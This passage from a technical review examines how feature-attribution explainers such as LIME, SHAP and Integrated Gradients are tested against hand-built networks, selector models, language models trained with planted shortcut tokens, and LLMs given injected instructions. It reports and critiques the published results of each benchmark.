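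The formula also shows how much LIME depends on the placeholder. If the placeholder contributes about as much to the score as the word does, the two terms cancel and the word gets a weight near zero, even if the word's contribution is large.

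## Can a neural network be built with known logic?

A list of if-then rules can only test explainers that work from inputs and outputs alone, such as LIME and Anchors. It has no hidden layers, which some explainers use, and no gradients, which Integrated Gradients and many others need. Gradients measure how fast the output changes when an input number changes slightly.

When an explanation method does poorly in a test on an ordinary trained network, the result is hard to interpret. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) gives the example of a picture of a bird. LIME highlights the bird's body, the tester blanks it out, and the network still classifies the picture as a bird. Either LIME was wrong or the network handles the damaged picture badly, and the test doesn't show which.

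Researchers have tried to get around this by setting a network's weights by hand so that it follows a chosen rule. They have also tried training a network as usual but restricting which words can reach its final prediction.

### Setting the weights by hand

Simple rules translate easily into network units. A common unit, the ReLU, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Two of them are enough for the last step of the beer model $m_O$, which clips the sum $s$ of the aspect scores:

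$$\max(-1,\min(1,s))=\mathrm{ReLU}(s+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)-1$$

The gradient is 1 between the two limits and 0 beyond them, which causes the saturation problem described earlier. In the review with an amazing appearance, a good smell and a bad taste, $s$ is exactly 1, where the gradient is 1 on one side and 0 on the other. A gradient-based explanation therefore depends on which value the software uses there. These two units do not attach each sentiment word to its aspect, which is the hard part of $m_O$.

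Zhang and colleagues built a much larger network from such units for AttributionLab. It looks at an image of coloured patches on a plain background and names the patch colour that covers the most pixels. Its basic component checks whether a whole number $x$ equals a chosen number $N$:

$$I_{>i}(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\bigr),\qquad I_N(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(I_{>N-1}(x)-I_{>N}(x)\bigr)$$

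The first function is 1 if $x$ exceeds $i$ and 0 otherwise, so the second is 1 only when $x$ equals $N$. Three of these checks identify a colour from its red, green and blue values, and later layers count the matching pixels. One version has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters. Pixels of a given colour raise that colour's score, pixels of the other patch colours lower it, and the background has no effect.

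Zhang and colleagues scored explainers with F1 and set the pass mark at 0.5. F1 combines the share of highlighted pixels that are relevant with the share of relevant pixels that are highlighted.

- DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often got the direction of their effect wrong. It passed when the test ignored signs and failed when the test considered positive or negative pixels separately.
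- Integrated Gradients and occlusion passed when their baseline was the true background colour, a dark grey. With black, a common default, they failed.
- LIME hides whole segments of an image at a time. It passed with two ways of dividing the image and failed with a third.

The last two results match the beer review results, where the weights depended on how the tester hid words and which words the tester hid together.

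AttributionLab also offers evidence about tests that alter the input and watch the prediction. Zhang and colleagues added a mode in which any unfamiliar colour disturbs the count unpredictably, to imitate a trained network's response to strange inputs. They then compared two rankings of the explainers, one based on the known answer and one based on each of three such tests. A rank correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement:

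| Test | Normal network | Network disturbed by unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Insertion adds pixels in order of importance, deletion removes them in that order, and Sensitivity-N removes random sets of pixels. Even on the normal network, insertion and deletion agreed only moderately with the known answer.

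### One behaviour per network

XAI-Units, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, uses many small networks instead of one large one. It pairs seven kinds of artificial table with hand-built networks that each isolate one behaviour. Besides the cancelling features described earlier, these include plain weighted sums, features that change another feature's weight, logical rules, irrelevant inputs and sudden changes in slope. Some of the mean squared errors against the expected weights were:

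| Explainer | Weighted sum | Interaction | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0.094 | 3.287 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0 | 0.073 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| LIME | 0 | 0.099 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| KernelSHAP | 0 | 0.128 | 0.355 | 0.352 |

Integrated Gradients appears to make no errors here, but the results in the interaction column depend on which attributions are counted as correct. Suppose a credit model multiplies salary by 0.8 for old clients and by 0.2 for young ones, and the baseline is a young client with no salary. For an old client with a salary of 1, the benchmark's formula attributes the full 0.8 to salary and nothing to age, because without a salary the score is 0 at any age. The Shapley values are 0.5 for salary and 0.3 for age. An explainer that computed Shapley values perfectly would therefore still show an error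 when measured against the benchmark's formula.

Another test seems to defeat its own purpose. Lee and colleagues want explainers to give weight to a feature whose value of 0 is informative, such as a heart rate of 0. But their published formula finds a feature's expected weight by setting the feature to 0 and measuring the change, so a feature that is already 0 always has an expected weight of 0.

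The benchmark exposed a software fault. DeepLIFT, an explainer that compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline input, had an error of 62.9 on the network with irrelevant inputs. Lee and colleagues traced this to Captum, a widely used library, which applied a normalization step to the wrong output. Applying the step to the right output reduced the error to 0. If the network had been trained instead of hand-designed, a tester might have attributed the error to the model.

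Little of this work concerns text. AttributionLab covers only images, and the hand-built networks in XAI-Units take only tabular data. XAI-Units also has a text test, but it uses a language model trained on altered data to react to a trigger word instead of a hand-built network.

### Hand-built networks for sequences

Hao (2020) set the weights of four LSTMs by hand in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, the closest match to text. An LSTM is a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a memory as it goes. Hao's networks read strings of letters or brackets.

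The simplest network decides whether a string contains more a's than b's. Its memory is a counter that rises by $v\approx0.46$ for each "a" and falls by the same amount for each "b". The score is $\tanh$ of the final count, which maps it to a number between −1 and 1. Like $m_O$, the network adds up opposing evidence, so Hao expected explanation methods to give the two letters weights of roughly equal size and opposite sign. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did so.

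Occlusion gave the letters attributions with the right signs but the wrong sizes. In "aaabb" the count ends at $v$. Hiding an "a" lowers the score by $\tanh(v)\approx0.43$, while hiding a "b" raises it by only $\tanh(2v)-\tanh(v)\approx0.30$, because $\tanh$ flattens as the count grows. Saliency, which uses the gradient alone, gave every letter zero. The network represents each letter by two numbers with equal and opposite gradients, which cancel when the explainer adds them.

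Two other networks solve the same task in different ways. Both look for any of the pairs "ab", "bc", "cd" and "dc" in a string, allowing other letters in between. One keeps seven counters, and the other moves between a fixed set of states. They classify every string identically, but the explainers gave very different results for them. Hao deleted the highest-scoring letter again and again until no pair was left, and recorded how much of the string this took:

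| Order of deletion | Counter network | State network |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Random | 96.1% | 96.1% |

Integrated Gradients was almost optimal on one network and hardly better than chance on the other. How well a gradient-based explainer does therefore depends on how the network carries out its rule as well as on which rule it computes. Hao found that Integrated Gradients gave visibly different explanations for three counter networks whose step sizes differed by less than 0.001.

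Occlusion's errors on the state network are artefacts of how it removes letters. The blank that replaces a letter resets the network's memory to its starting state, so hiding one letter also erases everything before it. In the beer models, hiding "Tastes" changed the meaning of "horrible" in a similar way.

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can also be built to follow written rules. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns programs in a small language called RASP into transformer weights. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that these compiled transformers differ from trained ones, often having more layers than they need and much larger embeddings, the vectors that represent words.

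*InterpBench* (2024) provides more realistic models by training transformers so that changing one of their parts has the same effect as changing the matching part of a compiled transformer. The collection has 85 of these, plus one that follows a simplified version of a mechanism researchers had proposed for GPT-2. Researchers mainly use such models to test methods that explain a network's internal parts. In principle, a tester could also write a rule like that of $m_S$ in RASP and compile it to get a beer model with both a known rule and gradients.

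### Restricting what a trained network can read

Unlike networks with hand-set weights, the networks that Camburu and colleagues use in *Can I Trust the Explainer?* learn from about 100,000 real beer reviews and their ratings. Each network has a selector, which takes the whole review and picks some of the words, and a predictor, which uses only those words to give a rating from 0 to 1. Training rewards accurate ratings and penalizes selections that are long or scattered, but it uses no labels for which words to pick. Camburu and colleagues trained separate networks for appearance, aroma and palate.

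One might assume that a word the predictor never sees cannot affect the rating. But it can affect which other words the selector picks. Camburu and colleagues call this kind of leak a handshake and illustrate it with a small set of rules:

1. If the review contains "very good", select "very" and return 1.
2. Otherwise, if it contains "not good", select "not" and return 0.1.
3. Otherwise, if it contains "good", select "good" and return 0.8.
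4. Otherwise, select nothing and return 0.5.

For "The movie was very good", the predictor receives only "very". The rating of 1 still depends on "good", which the selector used but did not pass on.

To exclude handshakes, Camburu and colleagues run the selector a second time, on the selected words alone. If $S_x$ stands for the words selected from review $x$, they keep the review only if

$$S_{S_x}=S_x.$$

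In the example, the selector picks nothing when given only "very", so the review fails the check. When a review passes, the predictor receives the same words both times and must give the same rating, so the selected words are a sufficient subset.

The paper also concludes that every unselected word has zero contribution. That doesn't follow, because unselected words can cancel each other out. Suppose a selector picks "bad" if a review contains "bad" but not "good", and otherwise picks "beer". The predictor returns 0.2 for "bad" and 0.5 for "beer". For "A beer with a good taste and a bad smell", the selector picks "beer", and does so again when given only that word. The review passes the check, but hiding the unselected word "good" would lower the rating from 0.5 to 0.2. In a later thesis, Camburu treats the check as proof only that the selected words are sufficient, and warns about such cancellations.

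A second filter keeps only reviews with at least one word that certainly mattered. Camburu and colleagues remove one selected word at a time and give the rest to the predictor. If the predicted rating changes by at least 0.1, which is one step on the reviewers' own rating scale, the word counts as clearly relevant. On average, only one or two of the 9 to 17 selected words per review qualified.

The two filters remove most of the data:

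| | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded for a possible handshake | 15.9% | 72.0% | 39.2% |
| Share of the rest discarded for lack of a clearly relevant word | 73.2% | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| Reviews left | 20,508 | 7,621 | 16,494 |

Together, these percentages leave only about 23%, 12% and 20% of the reviews. The 72% figure probably overstates how common handshakes are, because a review also fails if the second selection only drops an unimportant word such as "the". Camburu noticed that the two ratings were often very close even when the selections differed. The remaining reviews are unusual in that removing a single word noticeably changes the rating, so explainers might do better or worse on the others.

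### How LIME, SHAP and L2X did

In each remaining review, the clearly relevant words should rank above all the unselected words. Camburu and colleagues measure violations in three ways:

- **First word wrong:** the share of reviews in which the explainer's top-ranked word is an unselected one.
- **Any error:** the share of reviews in which at least one unselected word ranks above a clearly relevant word.
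- **Misranked words:** the average number of unselected words that rank above the lowest-ranked clearly relevant word.

| Aspect and measure | LIME | SHAP | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, first word wrong | 4.24% | 4.74% | 6.58% |
| Aroma, first word wrong | 14.79% | 4.24% | 12.95% |
| Palate, first word wrong | 2.92% | 2.65% | 12.77% |
| Appearance, any error | 24.39% | 16.81% | 28.85% |
| Aroma, any error | 32.08% | 13.53% | 31.61% |
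| Palate, any error | 13.93% | 9.20% | 29.83% |
| Appearance, misranked words | 7.02 | 1.16 | 3.54 |
| Aroma, misranked words | 12.74 | 0.83 | 4.41 |
| Palate, misranked words | 3.48 | 9.25 (doubtful) | 3.70 |

All three explainers do far better than chance. A random ranking would put an unselected word first in about nine out of ten reviews, since most words are unselected. For aroma, though, LIME's top word in about one in seven reviews was one the predictor never received.

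The figure of 9.25 for SHAP on palate can't be right if the other figures are. If only 9.20% of reviews contain an error, an average of 9.25 misranked words over all reviews means about 100 in each faulty review. The standard deviation would then be at least 29, but the paper reports 9.70. The thesis repeats these numbers, and both texts describe SHAP as misplacing about nine words on this aspect. SHAP has the lowest error for palate on the other two measures.

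L2X did worse than SHAP on almost every measure. Camburu and colleagues suspect this is because the number of words L2X selects must be set in advance. They set the number to 23, 18 and 13 for the three aspects, based on how many words human annotators had highlighted, but the networks may have relied on fewer. The comparison also rests on a single run of each explainer.

In one palate review, the network selected only the word "gorgeous". LIME and SHAP both ranked "mouthfeel" and "lacing" first, and L2X didn't place "gorgeous" among its top 13 words. "Mouthfeel" is a much more sensible reason for a palate rating than "gorgeous", so people judging plausibility might have approved of these explanations.

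### A necessary test

According to Camburu and colleagues, a faithful explainer must pass their test, but an unfaithful one might pass too. The test doesn't check how an explainer orders the selected words, though some of those words that didn't qualify as clearly relevant may matter a great deal in combination. An explainer could get a perfect score by putting the one clearly relevant word first and ordering all the others at random.

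Even the claim that a correct explainer must pass the test needs qualifying. Take the review "Tastes good, refreshing", where either sentiment word alone gives a taste score of 0.6. Suppose a network that follows this rule selects "Tastes" and "good". The selection passes the handshake check, and "good" counts as clearly relevant because the predictor's score drops to 0 without it. An explainer that ranks "refreshing" above "good" then gets an error, although its ranking is equally correct. Unselected words that cancel each other out can cause the same problem, and so can the difference in aims between Shapley and subset explainers.

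Camburu suggests further checks for such cases but leaves them for future work. If the unselected words alone produce the original rating, they contain another sufficient subset. If hiding one unselected word changes the rating, some unselected words must have been cancelling each other out. Neither check catches every case. For instance, when "amazing" and "awesome" both offset "horrible" and "awful", hiding any one of the four may change nothing.

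The test is also unsuitable for some gradient-based explainers. The selector either passes a word on or blocks it, so slightly changing an unselected word's input numbers normally doesn't affect the rating. An explainer that uses the gradient at the actual review would score every unselected word zero, even in a review with a handshake, and could pass the test largely because of how the network is built.

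With a full list of rules, a tester can calculate the right weight for every word and how much of that weight is an artefact of removing words. The selector test establishes only that one or two words in a review should rank above more than a hundred others, and only if no unselected words cancel each other out or offer another reason for the rating. However, it shows how explainers behave on a network trained on real reviews.

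## Can a known rule be planted in a trained language model?

Planting a rule in an ordinary network can give a fuller answer key than the selector networks did. The tester alters the training texts so that chosen words determine the label, trains the network as usual, and checks that it has learned the rule before testing whether explainers highlight those words. With a large language model, the tester can put the rule in the instructions instead.

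The difficult step is checking whether the network uses the planted words, because it can reach high accuracy without them. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found this problem in an earlier benchmark of dog and bird pictures, where the background always matched the animal. The benchmark's designers had concluded that a correct explanation should highlight only the background, since a network could classify the pictures from the background alone. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it was accurate with the background alone, with the animal alone and with both, so high accuracy couldn't show which one it relied on when it saw both.

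### Making the other words useless

Zhou and colleagues solve this by weakening the link between the original texts and their labels. Each text keeps its label with probability $r$ and otherwise gets the opposite one. A classifier that uses only the original text then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r,1-r)$. At $r=0.5$, nothing in the original text helps to predict the label. The tester then edits each text to match its new label, so any accuracy reliably above the limit must come from the edits.

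They applied this to 12,000 beer reviews. After assigning random labels, they changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. They then trained an LSTM with an attention layer, which classified over 97% of the 1,000 test reviews correctly. A classifier that ignored the articles would have less than a $10^{-240}$ chance of doing so well.

Attention weights did very badly as explanations of this network. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, when a good explanation would have given them nearly all of it. In a harder version, the articles in one half of each review matched the label and those in the other half were random. The averages over 11 training runs were:

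| Position of the useful articles | Attention on useful articles | Attention on useless articles |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 15.9% | 5.9% |
| Second half | 12.0% | 12.6% |

The results also varied greatly between runs. With the useful articles in the first half, one network attended almost exclusively to them, but the standard deviation across runs was 25.7 percentage points.

The network's structure probably explains part of this failure. The LSTM reads the review in both directions before the attention layer, so the vector for "beer" can also carry information about a nearby "the". Attention on "beer" might then pass on that information, but a user who sees "beer" highlighted can't know that.

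Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, which work much like the selector networks. In the simple version, nearly all of them selected articles almost perfectly. In the harder version, they also selected some useless articles, especially when trained by reinforcement learning. The selected words were enough for the prediction, but some were irrelevant to it.

Other words don't help the network predict random labels, but they could still shift its confidence without changing the label it predicts. Accuracy also can't show which articles the network uses, since most reviews contain several and any one is enough to determine the label. The total weight on all articles is therefore a fairer test than the weight on each.

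If the labels keep some of their original meaning, the answer key becomes less exact. Suppose a network has accuracy $p$ with the planted feature, whether or not the original evidence is present. It has at most $r$ with the original evidence alone and 0.5 with neither. Dividing the gain in accuracy by Shapley values gives the planted feature a share of at least

$$\frac{\tfrac12\bigl[(p-0.5)+(p-r)\bigr]}{p-0.5}=\frac{2p-r-0.5}{2p-1}.$$

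For a perfect network and $r=0.8$, this share is 70%. The exact share depends on how well the network could classify from the original evidence, so the tester knows only a lower bound. In experiments on bird photographs, SHAP's weight on a planted watermark fell as $r$ rose, as expected, but its weights on other planted changes, such as blurring, did not show this trend.

### Adding a shortcut to ordinary data

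Random labels also prevent the network from learning the original task. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, instead keep the original examples and labels and add 20% more examples that follow a planted rule. They make these by inserting artificial tokens into copies of real texts and setting the label accordingly. They used three rules:

- **Single token:** one special token indicates the first class and another indicates the second.
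- **Token in context:** the same tokens indicate the class only if a third special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both class tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

For the last two rules, they also inserted one of the tokens into some ordinary examples without changing the label, so that training would push the network to learn the combination.

They trained LSTMs and BERT, a language model pre-trained on large amounts of text, on short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. On test texts whose labels all followed the planted rule, every network was at least 99.7% accurate. Networks trained only on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so the other words in them didn't help predict the label. Planting the rules lowered accuracy on the original test data by at most 0.6 percentage points, averaged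 over the three rules.

Bastings and colleagues then measured how many of the explainer's top-ranked tokens belonged to the rule. They counted one token for the single-token rule and two for the others. Averaged over the three datasets, the results were:

| Explainer | LSTM, single | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered | BERT, single | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
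| Size of the gradient | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Gradient size was the best explanation method for BERT and the worst for the LSTM. Gradient times input was the best for ordered pairs on the LSTM but performed poorly on BERT. On the LSTM, it also found every single-token shortcut. Testing only this simplest rule would have greatly overstated the method's reliability, because its score fell to 0.35 on long film reviews when the shortcut required a second token beside the first.

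The scores also depended on each method's settings. The table uses the length of each token's gradient vector. Averaging the vector's components instead left every BERT score below 0.5. For ordered pairs in short reviews, Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 on BERT with a mask token as the baseline and 0.14 with a padding token. LIME generally improved when it used 1,000 altered copies instead of 100, but increasing the number to 3,000 helped little. All these figures come from a single training run per network, so small differences may be due to chance.

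The accuracy checks can't establish that a network trained on a two-token rule uses both tokens. Every test text for the ordered-pair rule contains both class tokens, so a network that used only the first would also score 100%. The ordinary training examples with only one of the class tokens discourage this, but neither check would detect it. If the network did ignore the second token, an explainer that found only the first would be correct but still score 0.5.

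The other explainers provide some evidence against this. For the token-in-context rule in short reviews, the gradient's size scored 0.50 on the LSTM, while LIME scored 0.84. LIME must have found both tokens in most texts, which would be unlikely if one of them had no effect. So the gradient probably missed tokens that the LSTM used.

Sentiment words could also influence a network that follows the planted rule. In a further test, Bastings and colleagues made the planted tokens always contradict the text's original label, and the results were very similar. This suggests that the planted tokens outweighed the ordinary evidence, but it may still have had some effect.

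### When the model follows the rule only sometimes

Artificial tokens that perfectly predict the label are an extreme case. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in film reviews and trained GPT-2, an older language model, to classify them. One name appeared only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones, and together they occurred in about 0.3% of the training set. Eshuijs and colleagues then swapped the names in about 10,000 test reviews and measured the accuracy:

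| Test reviews | Original name | Name linked to the same class | Name linked to the opposite class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84% | 97% | 54% |
| Negative | 70% | 87% | 33% |

Only the name changed, so it must have caused the difference. But the network still classified many reviews correctly when the name indicated the wrong label, so it relied only partly on the rule. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the network chose the label they indicated almost every time.

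An explainer is harder to grade when the model relies only partly on the planted rule. If the explainer ranks the actor's name low in a review, it may have missed the name's influence, or the name may have had little influence on that review. The tester therefore needs to swap the name in each review separately and record how much the score changes. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* reports average effects, which show that the rule influences the model but not which reviews it affects.

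*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tests, case by case, whether language models correctly report what influenced their answers to questions. Each question comes with a piece of information that points to an answer. The test checks whether that information influenced the model's answer and whether the model's attribution statement lists it. Omitting information that had an influence and listing information that had none count as separate errors. The same distinction would suit tests of highlights.

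Eshuijs and colleagues also looked for the rule inside GPT-2. They traced much of the name's effect to a few attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that move information between words. They then replaced the actor's name with a neutral one but copied in the activations that the negative name had produced along this path. This reproduced 57% of the name's effect on accuracy for positive reviews and 69% for negative ones. This is good evidence that the name affects the prediction through this path, though some of the effect must occur through other paths.

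### Sentences that differ only in gender

A planted rule can also use ordinary words. *GECOBench* (Wilming, Dox and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular books, each rewritten in a female, a male and a non-binary version. The classifier has to identify the version. One dataset changes every gendered word, so "She touches the heart of her aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his uncle". The other changes only the words that refer to the sentence's subject, so the same sentence becomes "He touches the heart of his aunt".

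The altered words are the answer key. Every other word appears equally often in each class, so on its own it says nothing about the label. Wilming and colleagues then trained different parts of BERT to see how the explanations changed. Fine-tuning means continuing to train existing weights instead of starting again. The accuracies on the test sentences were:

| Parts trained | All gendered words changed | Only subject words changed |
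|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% | 56.6% |
| Final classification layer | 98.7% | 90.2% |
| Final layer and new embeddings | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Final layer and fine-tuned embeddings | 99.8% | 97.4% |
| Final layer, with embeddings and attention fine-tuned | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| Small one-layer network, trained from scratch | 99.5% | 85.1% |

They score explanations by mass accuracy, the share of the total weight that falls on altered words:

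$$\mathrm{MA}=\sum_j s_jh_j$$

Here $s_j$ is the weight on word $j$, scaled so that the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and $h_j$ is 1 for altered words and 0 for the rest. An explanation that puts 0.9 on one of two altered words and 0.1 on an unaltered word scores 0.9. The measure doesn't penalize it for giving no weight to the other altered word, because the network may use only one of them.

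Integrated Gradients did best on all the BERT models, and LIME and Gradient SHAP, a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values, also did relatively well. Most scores were below 0.25 when only subject words changed, and many were above 0.25 when all gendered words changed. Part of that gap is unrelated to the explainers' quality, since even random weights score higher when a sentence contains more altered words.

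When all gendered words were changed, explanations were most accurate for the two models with trained embeddings and a frozen attention part. They were less accurate when only the final layer was trained or when the attention part was fine-tuned too. Yet all four models classified texts with at least 98.7% accuracy. Wilming and colleagues conclude that BERT's original embeddings carry gender associations from pre-training, that these associations show up in the explanations, and that retraining the embeddings reduces them.

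This is plausible, but the drop after fine-tuning attention is puzzling, because that model's embeddings were fine-tuned too. The difference may come from the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. An earlier version of *GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) lists a rate of 0.01 for fine-tuning the embeddings without attention and 0.000005 for fine-tuning both. At a rate 2,000 times lower, the embeddings may have stayed much closer to their original state. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of training more layers.

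### Does GECOBench measure faithfulness?

The matched sentences provide stronger evidence than accuracy on unrelated texts. If a network labels all three versions of a sentence correctly, the altered words must have caused its outputs to differ, because nothing else changed. But the unaltered words may still affect the outputs. Suppose a network adds 2 points towards "female" for "she" and 0.5 for "kitchen". It could classify every version correctly, because the pronoun outweighs "kitchen". A faithful explanation would give "kitchen" a fifth of the weight, and its mass accuracy would be only 0.8.

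Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that networks may use such associations. They define correctness by the data instead of the model, so a word should get weight only if it is statistically associated with the label. A baseline that doesn't use the network therefore scored highest in their comparison with BERT. It calculates how strongly each word varies with the label in the dataset and gives the same explanation for every model. This baseline is a useful upper reference point for their measure, but it could not reveal that one network uses "kitchen" and another doesn't.

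A word that has no association with the label by itself can still be useful to an accurate classifier. In the dataset where only subject words change, "aunt" appears in all versions of its sentence. A network that counts female and male words might subtract the contribution of "aunt" to find the gender of the subject. Wilming and colleagues call such features suppressor variables and suggest that they are one reason explainers fell short of the baseline.

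The small network trained from scratch helps to separate these possibilities because it has no associations from earlier training. Almost all explainers did better on it, and gradient times input nearly matched the baseline. That fits the view that pre-training adds other influences to BERT, but the small network's much simpler structure may also make it easier to explain. A tester could settle the matter by replacing unaltered words such as "kitchen" in each sentence and measuring whether the network's scores change.

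### Planting rules through instructions

Retraining a large language model is expensive, and many companies don't release their models' weights. *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (Sovrano, 2025) plants rules without training. A program around the model checks a condition and, if it holds, adds an instruction about how to write the answer. The paper tests global explanation methods, which describe behaviour over many inputs instead of explaining one prediction.

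The study used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1, which were already old by late 2026. Each model received between 4,179 and 10,544 topics about climate, health and gender equality, with a request to explain each one. Beforehand, the same model had rated every topic from 1 to 5 on 11 properties, such as how common or how positive it is. The program used these stored ratings to apply three sets of rules:

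1. If commonality is 4 or less, write a single sentence. Otherwise write several paragraphs.
2. If commonality is at most 2 and positivity is at least 3, write several paragraphs. If positivity is at least 4, also use subjective, negative framing.
3. Apply the second set, and also write in a convoluted way if the topic's rating for spanning several disciplines is 1, 3 or 5.

Sovrano measured the answers' length, readability, sentiment and subjectivity, and had a language model rate three other qualities. Pairing each condition with the measures it should affect gave 14 planted relationships. The explainers had to recover the conditions from the topic ratings and the measurements, without access to the text of the prompts or answers.

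RuleFit, an existing method, builds many decision trees, turns their branches into rules and keeps a small set that predicts the outcome. Sovrano's own method, RuleSHAP, uses SHAP's importance scores to steer both the building of the trees and the choice of rules. An exact recovery means that the top-ranked rule had the planted conditions and the right output. The average rates over the five models were:

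| Planted condition | RuleFit | RuleSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| One property | 40% | 67% |
| Two properties together | 32% | 72% |
| Disconnected values (third set) | 27% | 40% |
| All 14 relationships | 31% | 57% |

A single decision tree recovered none of the planted rules. RuleSHAP's recovery rate ranged from 36% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 79% on GPT-4o. SHAP alone ranked a relevant property first in about 40% of cases, but it doesn't produce rules, so its figure is for an easier task.

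For GPT-4o under the third set, the top rule for answer length required commonality below 2.5 and positivity above 2.5 on the original scale. Since ratings are whole numbers, this is exactly the planted condition of commonality at most 2 and positivity at least 3. But that condition comes from the second set. A rule made of simple thresholds can describe a range of ratings, but it cannot pick out 1, 3 and 5 while leaving out 2 and 4. The 40% may therefore partly reflect the recovery of easier conditions carried over into the third set.

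RuleSHAP's advantage also depends on requiring an exact match. Sovrano measured how closely the topics picked out by the top-ranked rules matched those picked out by the planted condition, using a correlation where 1 means perfect agreement. The median for the first rule was 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit. Someone who wants to know roughly when the behaviour occurs would gain little from RuleSHAP, though it more often states the condition correctly. Both methods also return many rules. RuleSHAP produced between 943 and 2,316 per model.

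Planting a rule this way controls when the model receives the instruction, but doesn't guarantee that the model obeys it. Sovrano therefore measured the association between topic ratings and answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The association between positivity and subjectivity was at least 0.73 for every model under the second set. Under the first set, the association between commonality and length ranged from 0.15 for the smaller Llama model to 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. All were statistically significant, but where the association was weaker, other factors may have had a large influence on the answers.

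An association can also exist without the planted rule. When Sovrano ran the models with no added instructions, GPT-4o already wrote longer answers about common topics, the same direction as the first rule. A stronger check would compare each topic's answer with and without the instruction. This would show how much of the difference in length the planted rule caused, and how much of the pattern the explainer found was already present without it.

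## Can explanations given as concepts or sentences be tested the same way?

Nearly all the explanations so far have been about words. Many explanations of language models are instead about concepts, such as food quality in a restaurant review, or give reasons in sentences. A tester can't check these against a list of the words in a rule, but can change one concept in a text, run the model again and record how the prediction changes. This change is the concept effect:

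$$E(x,c\to c')=m(x_{c\to c'})-m(x)$$

Here $x_{c\to c'}$ is the text $x$ after the tester has changed the concept's value from $c$ to $c'$.

### Exact answers from the beer models

The beer model $m_O$ adds up the scores of all aspects and clips the sum, while $m_S$ returns only the smell score. For "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste.", $m_O$ returns 1 and $m_S$ returns 0.6. The rules that Camburu and colleagues wrote give these concept effects:

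| Change to the review | Effect under $m_O$ | Effect under $m_S$ |
|---|---|---|
| Taste from "bad" to "good" | 0 | 0 |
| Smell from "good" to "bad" | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Appearance from "amazing" to "horrible" | −2 | 0 |

These edits hide no words, so each sentiment word stays with its aspect and there are no removal artefacts.

Improving the taste changes neither model's output. $m_S$ does not use the taste, and in $m_O$ the better taste raises the sum from 1 to 2.2, but clipping keeps the output at 1. Of the three changes, only the one to the appearance distinguishes the two rules.

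A different change to the taste would also distinguish $m_O$ from $m_S$. Replacing "bad" with "horrible" lowers the output of $m_O$ to 0.6 and leaves the output of $m_S$ unchanged. An effect of zero therefore shows only that one change to one review did not affect the model's output.

Averaging over several reviews is more informative than using only one. For example, four reviews combine an "amazing" or "horrible" appearance with a "good" or "bad" smell. Improving the taste from "bad" to "good" raises the output of $m_O$ by 1.2 in two of them and doesn't change it in the other two, so the average effect is 0.6. The average effect on $m_S$ is still 0.

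The effect of changing two concepts together also isn't always the sum of their separate effects. In the original review, changing the smell to bad lowers the output of $m_O$ by 1.2, and changing the taste to good has no effect. But if the tester makes both changes, the output stays at 1, because the better taste makes up for the worse smell. A list with one number per concept can't show this, and neither can a list of word weights.

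### Restaurant reviews edited by people

A tester can measure how a concept affects a trained model without knowing the model's rule, as long as there are pairs of texts that differ only in that concept. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) created such pairs by paying people to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews. Each edit made the opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise positive, negative or absent, and kept everything else the same. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster" becomes "Terrible lobster", while a complaint about a rude waiter stays. The full collection has 15,089 texts. Five people checked each edit, and in 99% of cases a majority agreed that the edited aspect had the intended value.

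The reference answer for each pair is the difference between the model's outputs on the two texts. An explainer's error is the distance between this difference and the effect it predicts. The researchers trained BERT to predict a rating of one to five stars and also collected ratings from people. On average, changing an aspect from negative to positive raised the ratings by these amounts:

| Aspect | People's ratings | BERT's predictions |
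|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
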